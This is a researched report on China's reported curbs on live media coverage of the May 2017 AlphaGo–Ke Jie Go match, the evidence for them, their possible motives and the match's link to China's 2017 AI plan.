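# China's reported curbs on live coverage of AlphaGo versus Ke Jie, May 2017

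## The match, Google's position in China and how media directives work

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, played three games of Go against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and won them all. Foreign media reported that week that the Chinese authorities had ordered domestic outlets not to cover the match live in any form, including video, photographs and text updates. Some journalists also described a separate instruction not to mention Google or its products. The evidence for the two orders differs, and either could have existed without the other. Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national plan for artificial intelligence, which some commentators have traced to the match.

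### The match

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The game began in China at least 2,500 years ago and was one of the accomplishments of a Confucian scholar. It later became a matter of national pride, partly because Japanese players dominated it for much of the twentieth century. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) describes how Nie Weiping's 11 straight wins in team matches against Japan in the 1980s set off a national "Go fever". In Caixin's *Man Falls to Machine in First Game of Champion Match at Go* (2017), David Moser, an academic at Capital Normal University in Beijing, said that the Chinese regard the game as part of their soft power.

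Ke, who was 19, had entered Nie's training school at seven and won his first world title at 17. He was a celebrity with a reputation for boasting. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, and Ke announced on the microblog platform Weibo that it could not beat him. According to The World of Chinese, the post increased his following from 18,000 to 420,000 in less than a week.

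Ke's confidence did not last. Around New Year 2017 an unknown player called "Master" won 60 online games against leading professionals. On 4 January Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo and that the quick-fire games had been a test, as Scientific American reported. Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity's Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017) reports that three of the wins were against Ke, while The World of Chinese mentions only two. Before the Wuzhen match Gu Li, a former world champion and a friend of Ke's, gave him a 10 per cent chance of winning even one game. People planning coverage in China that spring therefore had good reason to expect Ke to lose.

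AlphaGo played Ke Jie at the Future of Go Summit, which Google held on 23–27 May with the Chinese Go Association and the Zhejiang Provincial Sports Bureau. *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* (Hassabis and Fan, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the event, named the "Chinese Government" as a partner. The summit took place in the hall where Chinese leaders host the annual World Internet Conference. Parts of the Chinese state thus helped to put on the event whose live coverage other parts reportedly stopped.

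Ke took Black in the first game, on 23 May, and lost by half a point after 289 moves. He resigned the second game on 25 May after 155 moves, and the third on 27 May after 209.

Half a point is the smallest winning margin in Go. White receives compensation for moving second, called komi, which was 7.5 points in this match; the extra half point prevents a tie. Such a small margin does not necessarily mean that the game was close, because AlphaGo does not try to win by much. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes Hassabis telling the press after the game that "AlphaGo always tries to maximize its probability of winning", which he contrasted with maximising the margin. This was not apparent in Lee's match because all five games ended in resignation and nobody counted the points.

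The cause lies in the training. AlphaGo's neural network learns from games marked only as won or lost, and for any position it produces a number between 0 and 1, the estimated chance of winning. The program searches ahead from each candidate move and averages these estimates over the positions it reaches. Points enter only in so far as they affect the chance of winning. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, a paper on a Go program built to aim for high scores, offer a formula that makes the effect easy to see. They model the chance of winning as

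1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the expected lead in points after komi and β expresses how certain that lead is. Set β at 1 for illustration. In an even game, a gain of two points lifts the chance of winning from 50 to about 88 per cent. For a player already eight points ahead, two more points lift it from 99.97 to just under 100 per cent. At that stage a program of AlphaGo's kind has almost no reason to prefer the larger win, and it will give up points for a trifling gain in safety. The formula is a later model and not part of AlphaGo, but Morandin and colleagues trace AlphaGo's known wasteful moves late in the game to the same win-or-lose reward.

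The score of the first game is therefore a poor measure of how close Ke came. Okun, who reported from the summit, wrote that professionals thought AlphaGo tended to play slowly once it was ahead, and he gave the half-point result as an example. He also reported that, according to AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, the new version could give the one that beat Lee a three-stone head start, an enormous gap at this level. Silver cautioned that a handicap between two programs does not necessarily carry over to human opponents.

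The second game, which Ke resigned, was probably the closer contest. Google (2017) reported that AlphaGo's evaluation rated his first 50 moves as virtually perfect, and Silver said the program had rated the game as balanced until near the end. Google had reason to make the match seem close and to praise its guest, but Ke also said that in the middle of the game he had thought he was very close to winning. The third game was less suspenseful. An hour in, at the 38th move, Nie arrived to commentate and declared that AlphaGo, playing Black, had already won. That day, in *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced that the summit had been the program's last competitive event.

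### Google in China before the match

Google opened a search site for mainland China, google.cn, in 2006 and filtered its results to comply with Chinese rules. In 2010 it stopped censoring results, closed the site and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017), a Reuters report from the day of the first game, describes Google search as having been inaccessible behind the country's firewall since then. China also blocked Twitter and YouTube, which Google owns.

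These blocks limited who could see the match. Google streamed the games on YouTube, and DeepMind's executives posted updates on Twitter. Viewers in mainland China could follow either only with software to get round the firewall, and early in 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had begun a campaign against unauthorised connections of that kind. Most Chinese fans depended on Chinese broadcasters and websites for live pictures, so an order to those outlets not to show the match would have removed their only way to watch it live.

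Google was meanwhile trying to return to China. It had announced plans to bring its app store, Google Play, to the country, and in March 2017 it said its Translate app would be available to Chinese users. It had begun courting the Go world earlier. In 2016 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, visited Nie's school in Beijing, where Nie, Ke and Gu replayed for him from memory the opening of one of AlphaGo's games against Lee. Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, watched the first game in Wuzhen alongside Chinese officials.

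Reuters called the match a major "bridge-building exercise" for Google. The visits and product plans are on record, but the motive is Reuters's interpretation. Hassabis and Fan wrote about exploring the mysteries of the game and what machine learning could do for energy use and medicine. They praised Google Photos and Google Translate but did not mention the Chinese market. The commercial reading is still persuasive, because Google brought its chairman and its most famous program to a country that blocks its main services.

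### How officials instruct the media, and how the instructions leak

Four bodies share the work of censoring the Chinese media, according to *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (Green, Sprott and colleagues, 2024), a study for a commission of the US Congress: the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The party leadership sets the general line and passes it down. Responsibilities often overlap at the local level.

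Much of the daily control of online content happens without an order. Websites and internet providers are legally liable for what they carry, so they remove in advance anything that might get them penalized. When a website drops a live stream, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it was following an instruction or guessing what officials wanted.

A directive is a more explicit instruction to editors or website managers on whether and how to cover a particular event. China Digital Times' *Minitrue* series, whose name is short for George Orwell's Ministry of Truth, includes one on Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Addressed to "All regions, all websites", it limited them to copy from authoritative media and forbade changes to headlines. It also barred news and commerce sites from using their social media accounts or apps to cover the ceremony with pictures, video or any other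 kind of live broadcast. Censors had therefore already issued a ban on live coverage of a foreign-related event four months before the Wuzhen match.

Directives also cover subjects that are not obviously sensitive. Cook and Sykes (2014) analysed 318 of them in *With a Constant Stream of Media Directives, China's Leaders Micromanage the News* for Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights and press freedom. Of the 141 that dealt with government activity, 71 concerned misconduct such as corruption, but 56 concerned comparatively innocuous matters such as policy initiatives and official appearances. In 74 cases, the directive allowed only copy from the state news agency Xinhua. A directive about a Go match would take a common form, although its subject would be unusual.

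The orders are officially secret, and officials refuse to confirm whether they have blocked material online, as McDonald noted in his Associated Press report on the match. Xiao (2017) said in *Access to Information in the People's Republic of China*, his testimony to the same US commission on 4 May 2017, that editors and website managers often receive the orders orally. He gave no reason, but a likely one is that a spoken order leaves no document to copy. Officials have reason to avoid exposure because, in Xiao's view, censorship works best on people who are unaware of it, and exposure reduces public trust in the government.

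Xiao Qiang founded China Digital Times, a California-based site that collects, translates and publishes such instructions. By his count, it had gathered more than 2,700 by May 2017, issued by various government bodies since 2004. Journalists and others with an interest in free speech leak the instructions online, where the site's staff collect them. A typical text may therefore have passed from an official to an editor by word of mouth, then to a reporter whose notes were posted online and translated into English.

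China Digital Times warns readers in a standing note that its published wording may not be exact, since some directives are passed on orally, and that the date may be that of the leak rather than the order. It also cautions that some instructions come from local authorities or go only to specific sectors, and may not apply throughout China. The site withholds the name of the issuing body to protect its source, which is sensible, but that name would best show how far an order reached. The heading "All regions, all websites" shows that the inauguration directive applied nationwide, but the reach of a directive without such a heading is unclear.

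Outsiders have generally trusted the collection. Three years before the match, Cook and Sykes wrote that the documents are difficult to verify beyond the checks made by the site's own staff, but that they often match visible shifts in coverage and that observers of Chinese media generally consider them credible. Neither they nor Xiao were fully disinterested, since Cook and Sykes had built their own research on the collection and Xiao closed his testimony by asking Congress for more money for internet freedom work. Still, if the site had regularly published invented directives, later coverage would have exposed them, because a directive implies what Chinese outlets will do next. An outsider can test any single directive by comparing its text with what Chinese newspapers, broadcasters and websites carried in the following hours and days. Agreement is good evidence that an order of roughly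 the published kind existed, but much weaker evidence for the exact words, and it cannot establish a motive, which directives seldom state.

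## What Chinese media were reportedly told, and what they published

Chinese audiences faced three separate restrictions that week, which news reports often treated as one. The existing block on YouTube cut off Google's own stream. A new order, whose text leaked, banned live coverage. The restriction on using Google's name was an oral instruction that one unnamed journalist described to a reporter, and the press reports quote no written version of it.

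### The block on YouTube

McDonald wrote in his report on the first game that few Chinese web users could see it because censors had blocked Google's broadcast. The block may not have targeted this particular stream, since he also listed YouTube among the sites that China routinely blocks, and none of the reports describes a new technical measure against the match.

The block also cannot explain why 2017 differed from 2016. It was already in place during the Lee Sedol match, yet 60 million people in China watched that match online, according to a Google figure McDonald quoted. Most of them must have used Chinese sites, which did not show the games in May 2017.

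### The order against live coverage

IBTimes UK quoted more of the directive, as published by China Digital Times, than other outlets did. The order forbade every website, "without exception", to stream the match between Ke and AlphaGo, and any site that had already announced a stream had to withdraw it immediately. After the words "Again, we stress", it banned anyone from broadcasting the match live in any form, including text commentary, photography, video streams and "self-media accounts". It also barred websites, including their sports and technology channels, and desktop and mobile apps from sending news alerts or push notifications about the course or result of the match.

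The clause on announced streams implies that outlets had openly planned to show the games. CCTV-5, the sports channel of state broadcaster China Central Television, had scheduled live broadcasts that did not go ahead, according to the South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world’s top Go player, marking AI’s superiority over human mind*.

The order's restriction on text commentary mattered more for Go than it would for most sports, because a list of coordinates records a game completely and a fan can follow every move on a board at home. The order also covered "self-media", the Chinese term for accounts that individuals and small publishers run on platforms such as Weibo, so it applied to reporters and professional players who might have posted the moves from the hall under their own names.

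The clause on alerts applied to results as well as live coverage. A news app could publish an article about Ke's defeat but could not send readers an alert about it. Fans could still look up the result, but people with only a passing interest were less likely to see it.

The quoted text does not forbid articles after the game, recorded video, interviews or analysis of the moves. It does not restrict outlets to copy from Xinhua, as many directives do, and it gives no reason for the order. The leaked text names only AlphaGo and Ke, not Google or DeepMind, so it is no evidence for the restriction on naming Google.

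The order's scope is less clear. The quoted sentences address websites and apps but do not mention television stations or newspapers, though the ban on broadcasting "in any form" could be read as covering television. Broadcasters may have received a separate order. As usual, China Digital Times did not name the issuing body, but the pattern of compliance suggests it was a central office. The national broadcaster in Beijing, a platform in Shanghai and the internet company Tencent, based in Shenzhen, all did not show the match, which an order from one city or province would not easily explain.

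Several of the best-known reports of the ban go back to this one text. The Guardian took it from China Digital Times, as The Irish Times' reprint of the Guardian story, *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark*, shows. Agence France-Presse's *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) attributed the ban to a directive that had circulated widely online, and quoted the same passage in slightly different English. The agency probably translated the Chinese itself, but its copy may have come from the same leak. These two reports therefore add little independent support.

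Quartz, an American business news site, cited its own sources, three Chinese journalists who said the authorities had orally ordered their organisations not to broadcast the event of 23–27 May live. By their account, the order covered the whole summit, whereas the leaked text mentions only the match with Ke. A video editor at a Shanghai streaming platform said her company had already sent staff to Wuzhen and had to call them back after receiving the ban on 19 May, four days before the first game. Quartz did not make clear whether she was one of the three journalists.

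Two people involved in the summit told Wired that Chinese state television had pulled out two days before the first game. Wired's report, republished by GotchaMobi as *Google's AlphaGo Continues Dominance With Second Win in China*, adds that broadcasts by other local media stopped about half an hour into the game. According to the report, Google had until then seemed to have the cooperation of the local authorities.

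The Shanghai platform knew by 19 May, state television withdrew around 21 May, and some outlets were apparently still broadcasting on the morning of 23 May. The order may therefore have passed slowly through several offices, or officials may have repeated it when they saw that some outlets had not complied. The words "Again, we stress" may signal a reminder, or they may only refer back to the opening of the same text. Agence France-Presse wrote that the ban came abruptly, shortly before the first match. That may have been true for some outlets, but others had several days' notice.

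The existence of the ban is nonetheless well supported by the leaked text, Quartz's journalists, Wired's informants and the disappearance of the live broadcasts. Its exact wording is less certain because the leak is the only source for it.

### The instruction not to name Google

The evidence for the restriction on naming Google is much weaker. Of the three journalists who spoke to Quartz, one said his publication had been asked not to mention Google at all in its reports on the event. Another said his could name the company but not write about its products. Quartz reported neither instruction from the third.

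The two accounts conflict if both journalists were describing one national order, but not if different outlets received different instructions, or if officials passed on something vaguer, such as a request not to give Google publicity, and editors interpreted it for themselves. Either could happen with oral orders. The version about products cannot have been meant quite literally, because AlphaGo belonged to Google and no one could report the match without mentioning it. It presumably referred to products such as search, phone apps and cloud services.

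Other reporters inferred a restriction from what they read in the Chinese press. McDonald wrote that Chinese newspapers and websites had covered the first game only briefly and that none had mentioned Google, "suggesting they may have received orders" to avoid the name. He did not list the outlets he had checked. Wired's reporter found that most local outlets had left Google out, "apparently under orders from local authorities". Neither reporter cited anyone who had received such an order. The Associated Press was more cautious after the second game. In the version Macau Daily Times (2017) printed, the agency described state media reports as brief, "possibly reflecting Beijing's antipathy toward Google", and did not suggest an order about the name.

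The omission of Google from an article is weak evidence of an order to leave it out. Editors who knew of the company's poor relations with the government could have made that choice themselves, and a writer short of space may feel that "AlphaGo" is enough.

Accounts that credit the Guardian with reporting the restriction on Google's name are mistaken. The Guardian's story, as The Irish Times reprinted it, reports the ban on live coverage but does not mention an instruction about Google's name. It cites Quartz only for the Shanghai platform that withdrew its staff. The confusion may have come from summaries such as the one in IBTimes UK, which described the Guardian's report of the ban and, two paragraphs later, the journalists' statements to Quartz. IBTimes UK attributed both correctly, but a hurried reader could easily merge them.

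### What Chinese outlets carried

The lack of live broadcasts closely matches the leaked order. South China Morning Post reported that viewers could not find the match on Tencent or Sina, two of the most popular streaming services. The Associated Press found that none of China's dozens of video sites carried the games live. This seems to conflict with Wired's report of broadcasts that ran for half an hour, unless the agency did not count streams that stopped so early.

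Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, reported on the day of the first game that the video site Youku and China Central Television had not broadcast it. The site did not mention any order restricting coverage, and its only explanation was a joke that AlphaGo's reputation had apparently preceded it. A Chinese outlet could therefore report that the broadcasts were missing.

Quartz reported that several streaming sites, including Bilibili, a video platform popular with young people, copied each move onto their own boards in real time, without any pictures from the hall. This appears to breach the wording of the directive, which forbade live coverage in any form. The sites may have judged that a diagram was safe, or officials may have cared mainly about pictures of the event and tolerated the rest. Either way, the ban did not cut the public off from the games as completely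 as some headlines suggested. People who knew where to look could follow the play, though without seeing Ke, the commentators in Wuzhen or Google's branding.

A recording of the first game was on Youku by the following night, according to the Associated Press. This too fits the directive, which did not mention recordings.

Accounts of the television coverage conflict. McDonald wrote that there was no television coverage of the first game, while others have claimed that Zhejiang TV, the broadcaster for Wuzhen's province, covered the match for a national audience. McDonald's statement was slightly too strong, because Zhejiang's government television did show a 90-second report on the first game. The title of a video on the search company Baidu's site also describes it as a recording of a special programme with Zhejiang Satellite TV's commentary on Ke's match with AlphaGo. Neither item shows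 that the station carried a game live. The rules would have allowed both a short news report and a programme broadcast afterwards, so Zhejiang TV's coverage does not contradict the ban.

State television also had reporters at the match. After the second game, one from CGTN, the state's English-language news channel, asked Ke a rapid series of questions in English, and he replied that a Chinese reporter should ask a Chinese player questions in Chinese. Caixin's *Language Brouhaha Overshadows Champ’s Loss to Machine at Game of Go* (2017) recounts that the channel apologised on Weibo, where the apology drew thousands of comments. CGTN also interviewed Ke after the summit. The authorities evidently did not want to keep the match out of the news altogether.

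Many written reports appeared, and several named Google prominently. Ma's (2017) report for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, *AlphaGo 1, human 0 in first of 3 games*, began "Google's artificial intelligence program AlphaGo". Ma also mentioned that the program could run from a single computer connected to Google's cloud server, which would have broken even the milder rule against writing about the company's products. Shanghai Daily also named Google in the first sentence of its report, Shine's *World’s best beaten by the ‘Go god’*. Several sentences in that report are identical to ones in Agence France-Presse's coverage that week, so the paper appears to have used foreign agency copy without removing the name. Sixth Tone and Caixin named Google too, and Sixth Tone did so on the same day that McDonald reported nobody had.

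All four of these reports were in English. Chinese publications in English have many foreign readers, and officials may hold them to looser rules, so these reports show only that the Google-name restriction did not bind every outlet. Chinese-language coverage is a better test. In April the science journal Keji Daobao had introduced AlphaGo as Google's Go software in a short item about the coming match, *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭* (2017). If the newspapers and websites that McDonald checked were mostly in Chinese, their not mentioning the company a month later would be a change, and it would fit the journalist's account to Quartz.

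Chinese-language outlets continued to report on the match. Tencent's news portal QQ, for example, interviewed Wang Runan of the Chinese Go Association about the first game, and Ma quoted the interview in China Daily. Sina ran an article on 25 May about how much stronger AlphaGo had become in a year, and Sohu reported two days later that the association had awarded the program the highest professional rank, 9-dan. The Sina and Sohu headlines named AlphaGo but not Google.

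On 24 May, the day after the first game, Zhou Jiangong, chief executive of the financial media group Yicai, held a public conversation with Schmidt at the summit's AI forum, as Google (2017) announced on its Chinese-language blog. His appearance does not show what Yicai's reporters were allowed to publish, but it suggests that officials had not forbidden all public association with Google.

On this evidence, some outlets probably received an instruction about Google, but a uniform national ban on using the company's name is unlikely. A systematic search of Chinese-language newspapers from that week could settle how far the instruction reached.

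### How viewers, Google and the authorities responded

Many Chinese fans discovered the ban when they looked for a stream on the morning of the first game. One Weibo user quoted by Quartz could not understand "why a game held in China cannot be broadcast in China". Another wrote, in a post that Agence France-Presse translated, "I just lost my chance to witness such a historic moment." A third asked whether the political climate had become so dangerous that the media could no longer cover something the public cared about. Agence France-Presse's report at the end of the match, which Hong Kong Free Press carried, described the reaction as angry and scornful.

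Foreign reporters selected these posts, and nobody measured how common such complaints were. The posts do show that censors had not removed every criticism of the ban from Weibo by the time the reporters looked. Other users discussed the game itself. Sixth Tone found that some mocked Ke for his old boasts, while a larger number called him a hero whatever the result.

The authorities never explained the ban. Quartz sent questions over Twitter to the State Council Information Office, the government's press office, and received no reply. Google did not answer Quartz either, and Agence France-Presse could not immediately reach a spokesman. Google was best placed to describe how the arrangements broke down, but it gave no account that week. It was a guest in Wuzhen and hoped to return to the Chinese market, so it had obvious reasons to stay quiet. In July The World of Chinese, a Beijing magazine,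 published a long report from the summit. The report described the press room, the commentary room and the journalists drafting their stories during the third game, but did not mention the ban.

Two Chinese articles from 2026 also recalled the match without mentioning that most Chinese viewers could not watch it. Xinmin Weekly (2026), in a February piece prompted by Nie's death, said that many people outside the Go world had first heard of Ke because of his three games against AlphaGo. It attributed the sensation to the contest between man and machine and to Ke's boast the year before the match. In July, when the South Korean champion Shin Jin-seo played the Go program KataGo, Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) recounted Ke's 3–0 defeat and his tears after the last game.

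The omission may not reflect censorship, since two articles are a small sample and both were about other subjects. Neither passage names Google either, but a writer in 2026 had little reason to fear an instruction from nine years earlier. If Xinmin Weekly is right about how Ke became widely known, the ban did little to keep the match from the public in the long run.

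## Why the authorities may have restricted coverage

The authorities never explained the ban, so every account of their motives is a hypothesis. The Cyberspace Administration of China did not respond to a request for comment for The New York Times' *Google's AlphaGo Defeats Chinese Go Master in Win for A.I.* (2017). Commentators at the time pointed mostly to national pride or to the government's quarrel with Google. The ban may also have been part of a general restriction of live media that year.

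### National pride

The Guardian suggested, in the story that The Irish Times reprinted, that the government feared a worse defeat than the half-point loss in the first game would hurt the pride of a country that holds Go dear. It cited no source. This explanation is plausible only if officials expected Ke to lose badly and thought the public would see his loss as a national one. It is reasonable to think they expected a bad loss, since AlphaGo had already beaten Ke online and at least one platform received the ban four days before play began.

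Clay Shirky, a professor at New York University Shanghai, told The New York Times that it is a problem for China when something special about the country becomes another task that Google's AI does best, "because it threatens the specialness of the culture". On this view, Google's ownership of AlphaGo matters as much as Ke's nationality.

If officials wanted to protect national pride, they would probably have tried to keep the defeat from the public. The ban on alerts about the result fits that motive, but its wording may have been routine, because censors were adapting their orders to mobile phones in 2017, whatever the subject. In Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2018), Cook analysed the 43 directives known to have leaked that year. Some told editors not to send push notifications about a story, an instruction that had not appeared in leaked directives in earlier years. Nearly a third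 ordered editors to play down stories that might attract wide attention.

Other evidence fits less well with the idea that officials wanted to hide the result. On the day of the second game, Reuters reported that local news outlets and social media had widely covered the match (Fortune, 2017). Ke posted about it to some 3.5 million followers on Weibo. Shortly before the match, Caixin reported, he said on a China Central Television programme that he was not afraid of being ridiculed for a defeat. Officials who wanted to hide the result would hardly have tolerated all this, or the recording on Youku. They may still have wanted to avoid a large audience watching the champion lose live, and have minded less about articles afterwards.

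A directive from November 2017 shows that a sporting defeat could attract the censors' attention. China's men had failed to get past the semi-finals of a table tennis tournament in Germany, a year after the country won all four Olympic gold medals in the sport. According to the text published by China Digital Times, censors told websites to "cool this story down", leave out the reassignment of the popular former head coach, Liu Guoliang, and remove information harmful to leaders of the state sports administration. In June the world's top three players had forfeited matches in protest at Liu's removal. The defeat had revived an argument about how officials ran the sport, and a wish to protect those officials explains the order at least as well as wounded pride does, whereas no comparable scandal surrounded Ke.

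The reported scope of the ban is also hard to explain by pride. Quartz's three journalists said the ban covered the whole summit. DeepMind had announced that the programme would include "Pair Go", in which two Chinese professionals played each other, each with AlphaGo as a partner. A Chinese player was certain to win that game, so pride gave officials no reason to keep it off the air. This objection holds only if the journalists were right, because the leaked text describes a narrower ban.

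### The dispute with Google

Some Chinese internet users blamed the ban on Google's history with the government, according to Agence France-Presse's *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again*. The agency called it awkward that Google's logos were clearly visible on the live streams. Quartz also described the long rift between Google and Beijing as background to the ban, but none of its interviewees gave this as the reason.

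This explanation works only if officials were willing to let Google hold an event in China but not to let it advertise to the whole country. A Chinese broadcaster can edit a recording but has little control over live pictures from a hall that Google has decorated. The summit also promoted other Google products. At the AI forum on 24 May, according to Google's Chinese blog, the senior researcher Jeff Dean presented uses of machine learning in Google Photos and in Gmail, which was one of the services that China blocked.

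This account would explain the restriction on Google's name, particularly the version in which journalists could name the company but not write about its products. It would also explain why a ban might cover the whole summit. Bilibili and other sites were apparently able to run boards of the game, which revealed Ke's defeat as fully as any video but did not show Google's branding. That is consistent with this account too. The directive's ban on live text commentary fits less well, because text cannot show a logo.

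Chinese sports bodies held the event with Google, and Quartz noted that Beijing had said it would welcome the company back if it respected Chinese law. Both facts count against simple hostility to Google as the motive, though neither rules out a wish to limit its publicity. The earlier match against Lee Sedol is stronger evidence against a motive related to Google, because Google owned AlphaGo then too and tens of millions of people in China watched online. Officials may have objected more in 2017 because Google was hosting the match in China while trying to return to the market, but no source shows that they reasoned this way.

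A later match helps distinguish between the two explanations. On 27 April 2018, Ke lost to Golaxy, a Chinese program, in Fuzhou. Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018) includes a screenshot from a livestream of the game, which the web portal Sina's technology account had posted on Weibo. Lin Jianchao, the head of the Chinese Go Association, said the match was partly meant to show off the level of AI in China.

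| Match | Program's origin | Losing player | Place | Live in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Google | Lee Sedol, South Korea | Seoul | Watched online |
| May 2017 | Google | Ke Jie, China | Wuzhen | Reportedly banned |
| April 2018 | China | Ke Jie, China | Fuzhou | Livestreamed |

Of the three matches, officials restricted the one in which Google's program beat a Chinese champion in China. They evidently did not object to every broadcast of a Google program winning or of a machine beating China's best-known player. This supports Shirky's version of the pride argument, in which the embarrassment lay in losing to Google, but it equally supports an objection to Google staging a show in the country. Three matches are too few to show which explanation is right. The comparison with 2018 is also imperfect, because Ke had lost to machines several times by then and another defeat was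 no great shock.

### Control of live media

The authorities may have restricted coverage because live material reaches the public before an editor or censor can check it. They also restricted live coverage of events that involved neither Google nor a Chinese defeat, as we would expect if this was their main concern.

An early example is the Academy Awards of February 2016. The video site iQiyi called off a live broadcast on the eve of the ceremony, and another site, Douyu, cancelled its own. China Digital Times' *Oscar Streams Canceled as Online Video Rules Tighten* (2016) quotes a person close to the websites who attributed the cancellations to the companies' "consideration of policy risks". Chinese internet users suspected that the reason was two of the nominated documentaries, one of them about the revolution in Ukraine. A state-run film site showed the ceremony about 15 minutes late,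 a delay that would give an editor time to remove something, and often cut away to trailers with a message that it had lost the signal. The reports mention no official order, so iQiyi and Douyu may have acted on their own guess about what officials wanted.

The January 2017 directive on Donald Trump's inauguration explicitly restricted both live coverage and the prominence of reports. According to the text China Digital Times published, reports could not appear in the top five lines of the main news section on website homepages or on the front screens of mobile apps. Officials had clear diplomatic reasons to manage news about a new American president, but a board game is less obviously sensitive.

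The closest case in time came on 8 May, when the Beijing branch of the Cyberspace Administration ordered five large web portals to stop live newscasts immediately. According to Caixin Global's *Cyberspace Officials Order Unqualified Portals to End Live News* (2017), the portals were publishing original news without the required affiliation to a state-approved publication. They had also broken a rule, issued the previous November, that an authorised editor must check scripts for livestreamed news before broadcast. The five included Sina and Tencent, the two services on which the South China Morning Post reported that viewers could not find the match. The Shanghai platform received its ban 11 days after the order. However, the order concerned programmes with news anchors and hosts, so officials would have had to interpret it broadly to cover a Go match.

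On 22 June, after the summit, the national broadcasting regulator told Sina Weibo, the news portal ifeng.com and the video site AcFun to stop streaming video and audio. According to Caixin Global's *Weibo and Other Websites Barred From Video Streaming by Authority* (2017), the regulator said it acted because the companies lacked licences and had carried political and social commentary that promoted "negative voices". The authorities published and explained this order, whereas the instruction about AlphaGo was secret and unexplained.

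This general tightening explains why a ban on live coverage was an easy option, but not why officials chose this match. The May and June orders applied to commercial companies that lacked permission for certain services, so they cannot explain state television's withdrawal. Foreign live sport was not banned outright either, as Weibo had made a deal in 2016 to stream American professional football. The leaked directive named this match specifically, so somebody must have had a reason to single it out.

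The Communist Party congress of October 2017 may have made officials more cautious. The Associated Press' *China tightens online video controls, jolting investors* (2017) described the June orders as part of efforts to tighten media control before the congress, at which Xi Jinping was due to receive a second term as party leader. Citizen Lab's *Managing the Message* (2017) found that the chat app WeChat had blocked keywords related to the congress, including neutral references to official policy, more than a year in advance, so preparations began well before May. But the Associated Press did not mention the congress in either of its reports on the match, and neither did the Guardian, Quartz, Agence France-Presse or The New York Times, so the link rests only on timing.

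### Mixed motives and separate agencies

These explanations are compatible. An official who had not objected to coverage of the Lee Sedol match might still have objected to showing a Chinese champion lose beneath Google's logo, and might have been more willing to refuse in a year of strict media control. Refusing a broadcast carried little risk for that official, who could have faced serious consequences for approving one that went wrong. Different people may also have supported the same ban for different reasons.

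Different state bodies handled the summit and the media, so the restrictions need not mean that officials changed their minds. The Chinese Go Association and the Zhejiang sports bureau could gain prestige and strong competition from the event, but they did not control national broadcasters or websites. The propaganda and internet authorities did, and they had no stake in the tournament's success. China Central Television had scheduled live coverage, which suggests that its planners knew of no objection until late. Wired reported that Google seemed at first to have the cooperation of local authorities, which also suggests that the objection came late.

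But no insider has described such a disagreement, and a single central office could have chosen both policies on purpose. Hosting the summit gave Chinese players and researchers direct contact with DeepMind, and restricting the broadcast denied Google a mass audience. The two decisions would conflict only if officials had wanted the public to follow the event.

In the best-known interpretation, McDonald saw the official response as a sign that the party's hopes for Chinese technology clashed with its determination to control the information people receive. The New York Times similarly wrote that officials had shown "conflicted feelings" by cutting off the streams while state media promoted AI. The contrast is real, but the ban did little to obstruct Chinese AI research, since specialists could attend the summit or study the moves afterwards. McDonald described a tension between two policies,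 but he called the reason for suppressing the coverage unclear.

### Google's later efforts in China

Google kept trying to return to China after the ban. In December 2017 it announced an AI research centre in Beijing, and the authorities did not prevent it, although Google's search engine and other main services remained blocked. This suggests that officials distinguished between Google's research, from which China could benefit, and its consumer products. In May, one journalist had described a similar distinction, being allowed to name Google but not to write about its products.

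In August 2018 the news site The Intercept reported that Google had been working since spring 2017, about the time of the match, on a censored search app for China code-named Dragonfly. Google employees protested against the project and American politicians criticized it. In July 2019 a Google executive, Karan Bhatia, told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated it. Since much of the known opposition came from these two groups, Dragonfly's failure is poor evidence of what Chinese officials thought of Google at the time of the match.

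## Whether the match led to China's 2017 AI plan

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, 54 days after Ke Jie lost his last game to AlphaGo. Commentators have called the match, or AlphaGo's victories in general, China's "Sputnik moment". The phrase refers to the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, which alarmed the American public and led the US government to found NASA and spend more on science education.

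People use the phrase for claims of different strength. Some mean that Ke's defeat caused the plan. Others mean that AlphaGo, above all by beating Lee Sedol in 2016, gave urgency to work that Chinese officials had already begun. The match may also have become a symbol only afterwards, because it made a good opening for the story of China's rise in AI. The dates are strong evidence against the claim that Ke's defeat caused the plan, since officials were drafting the plan more than two months before he played.

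### What the plan contains

The State Council's 2017 AI plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated the whole plan into English in *Full Translation*.

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
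| 2030 | China is the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time. The core industry would have to grow by roughly 21 per cent a year throughout the 2020s to meet the targets.

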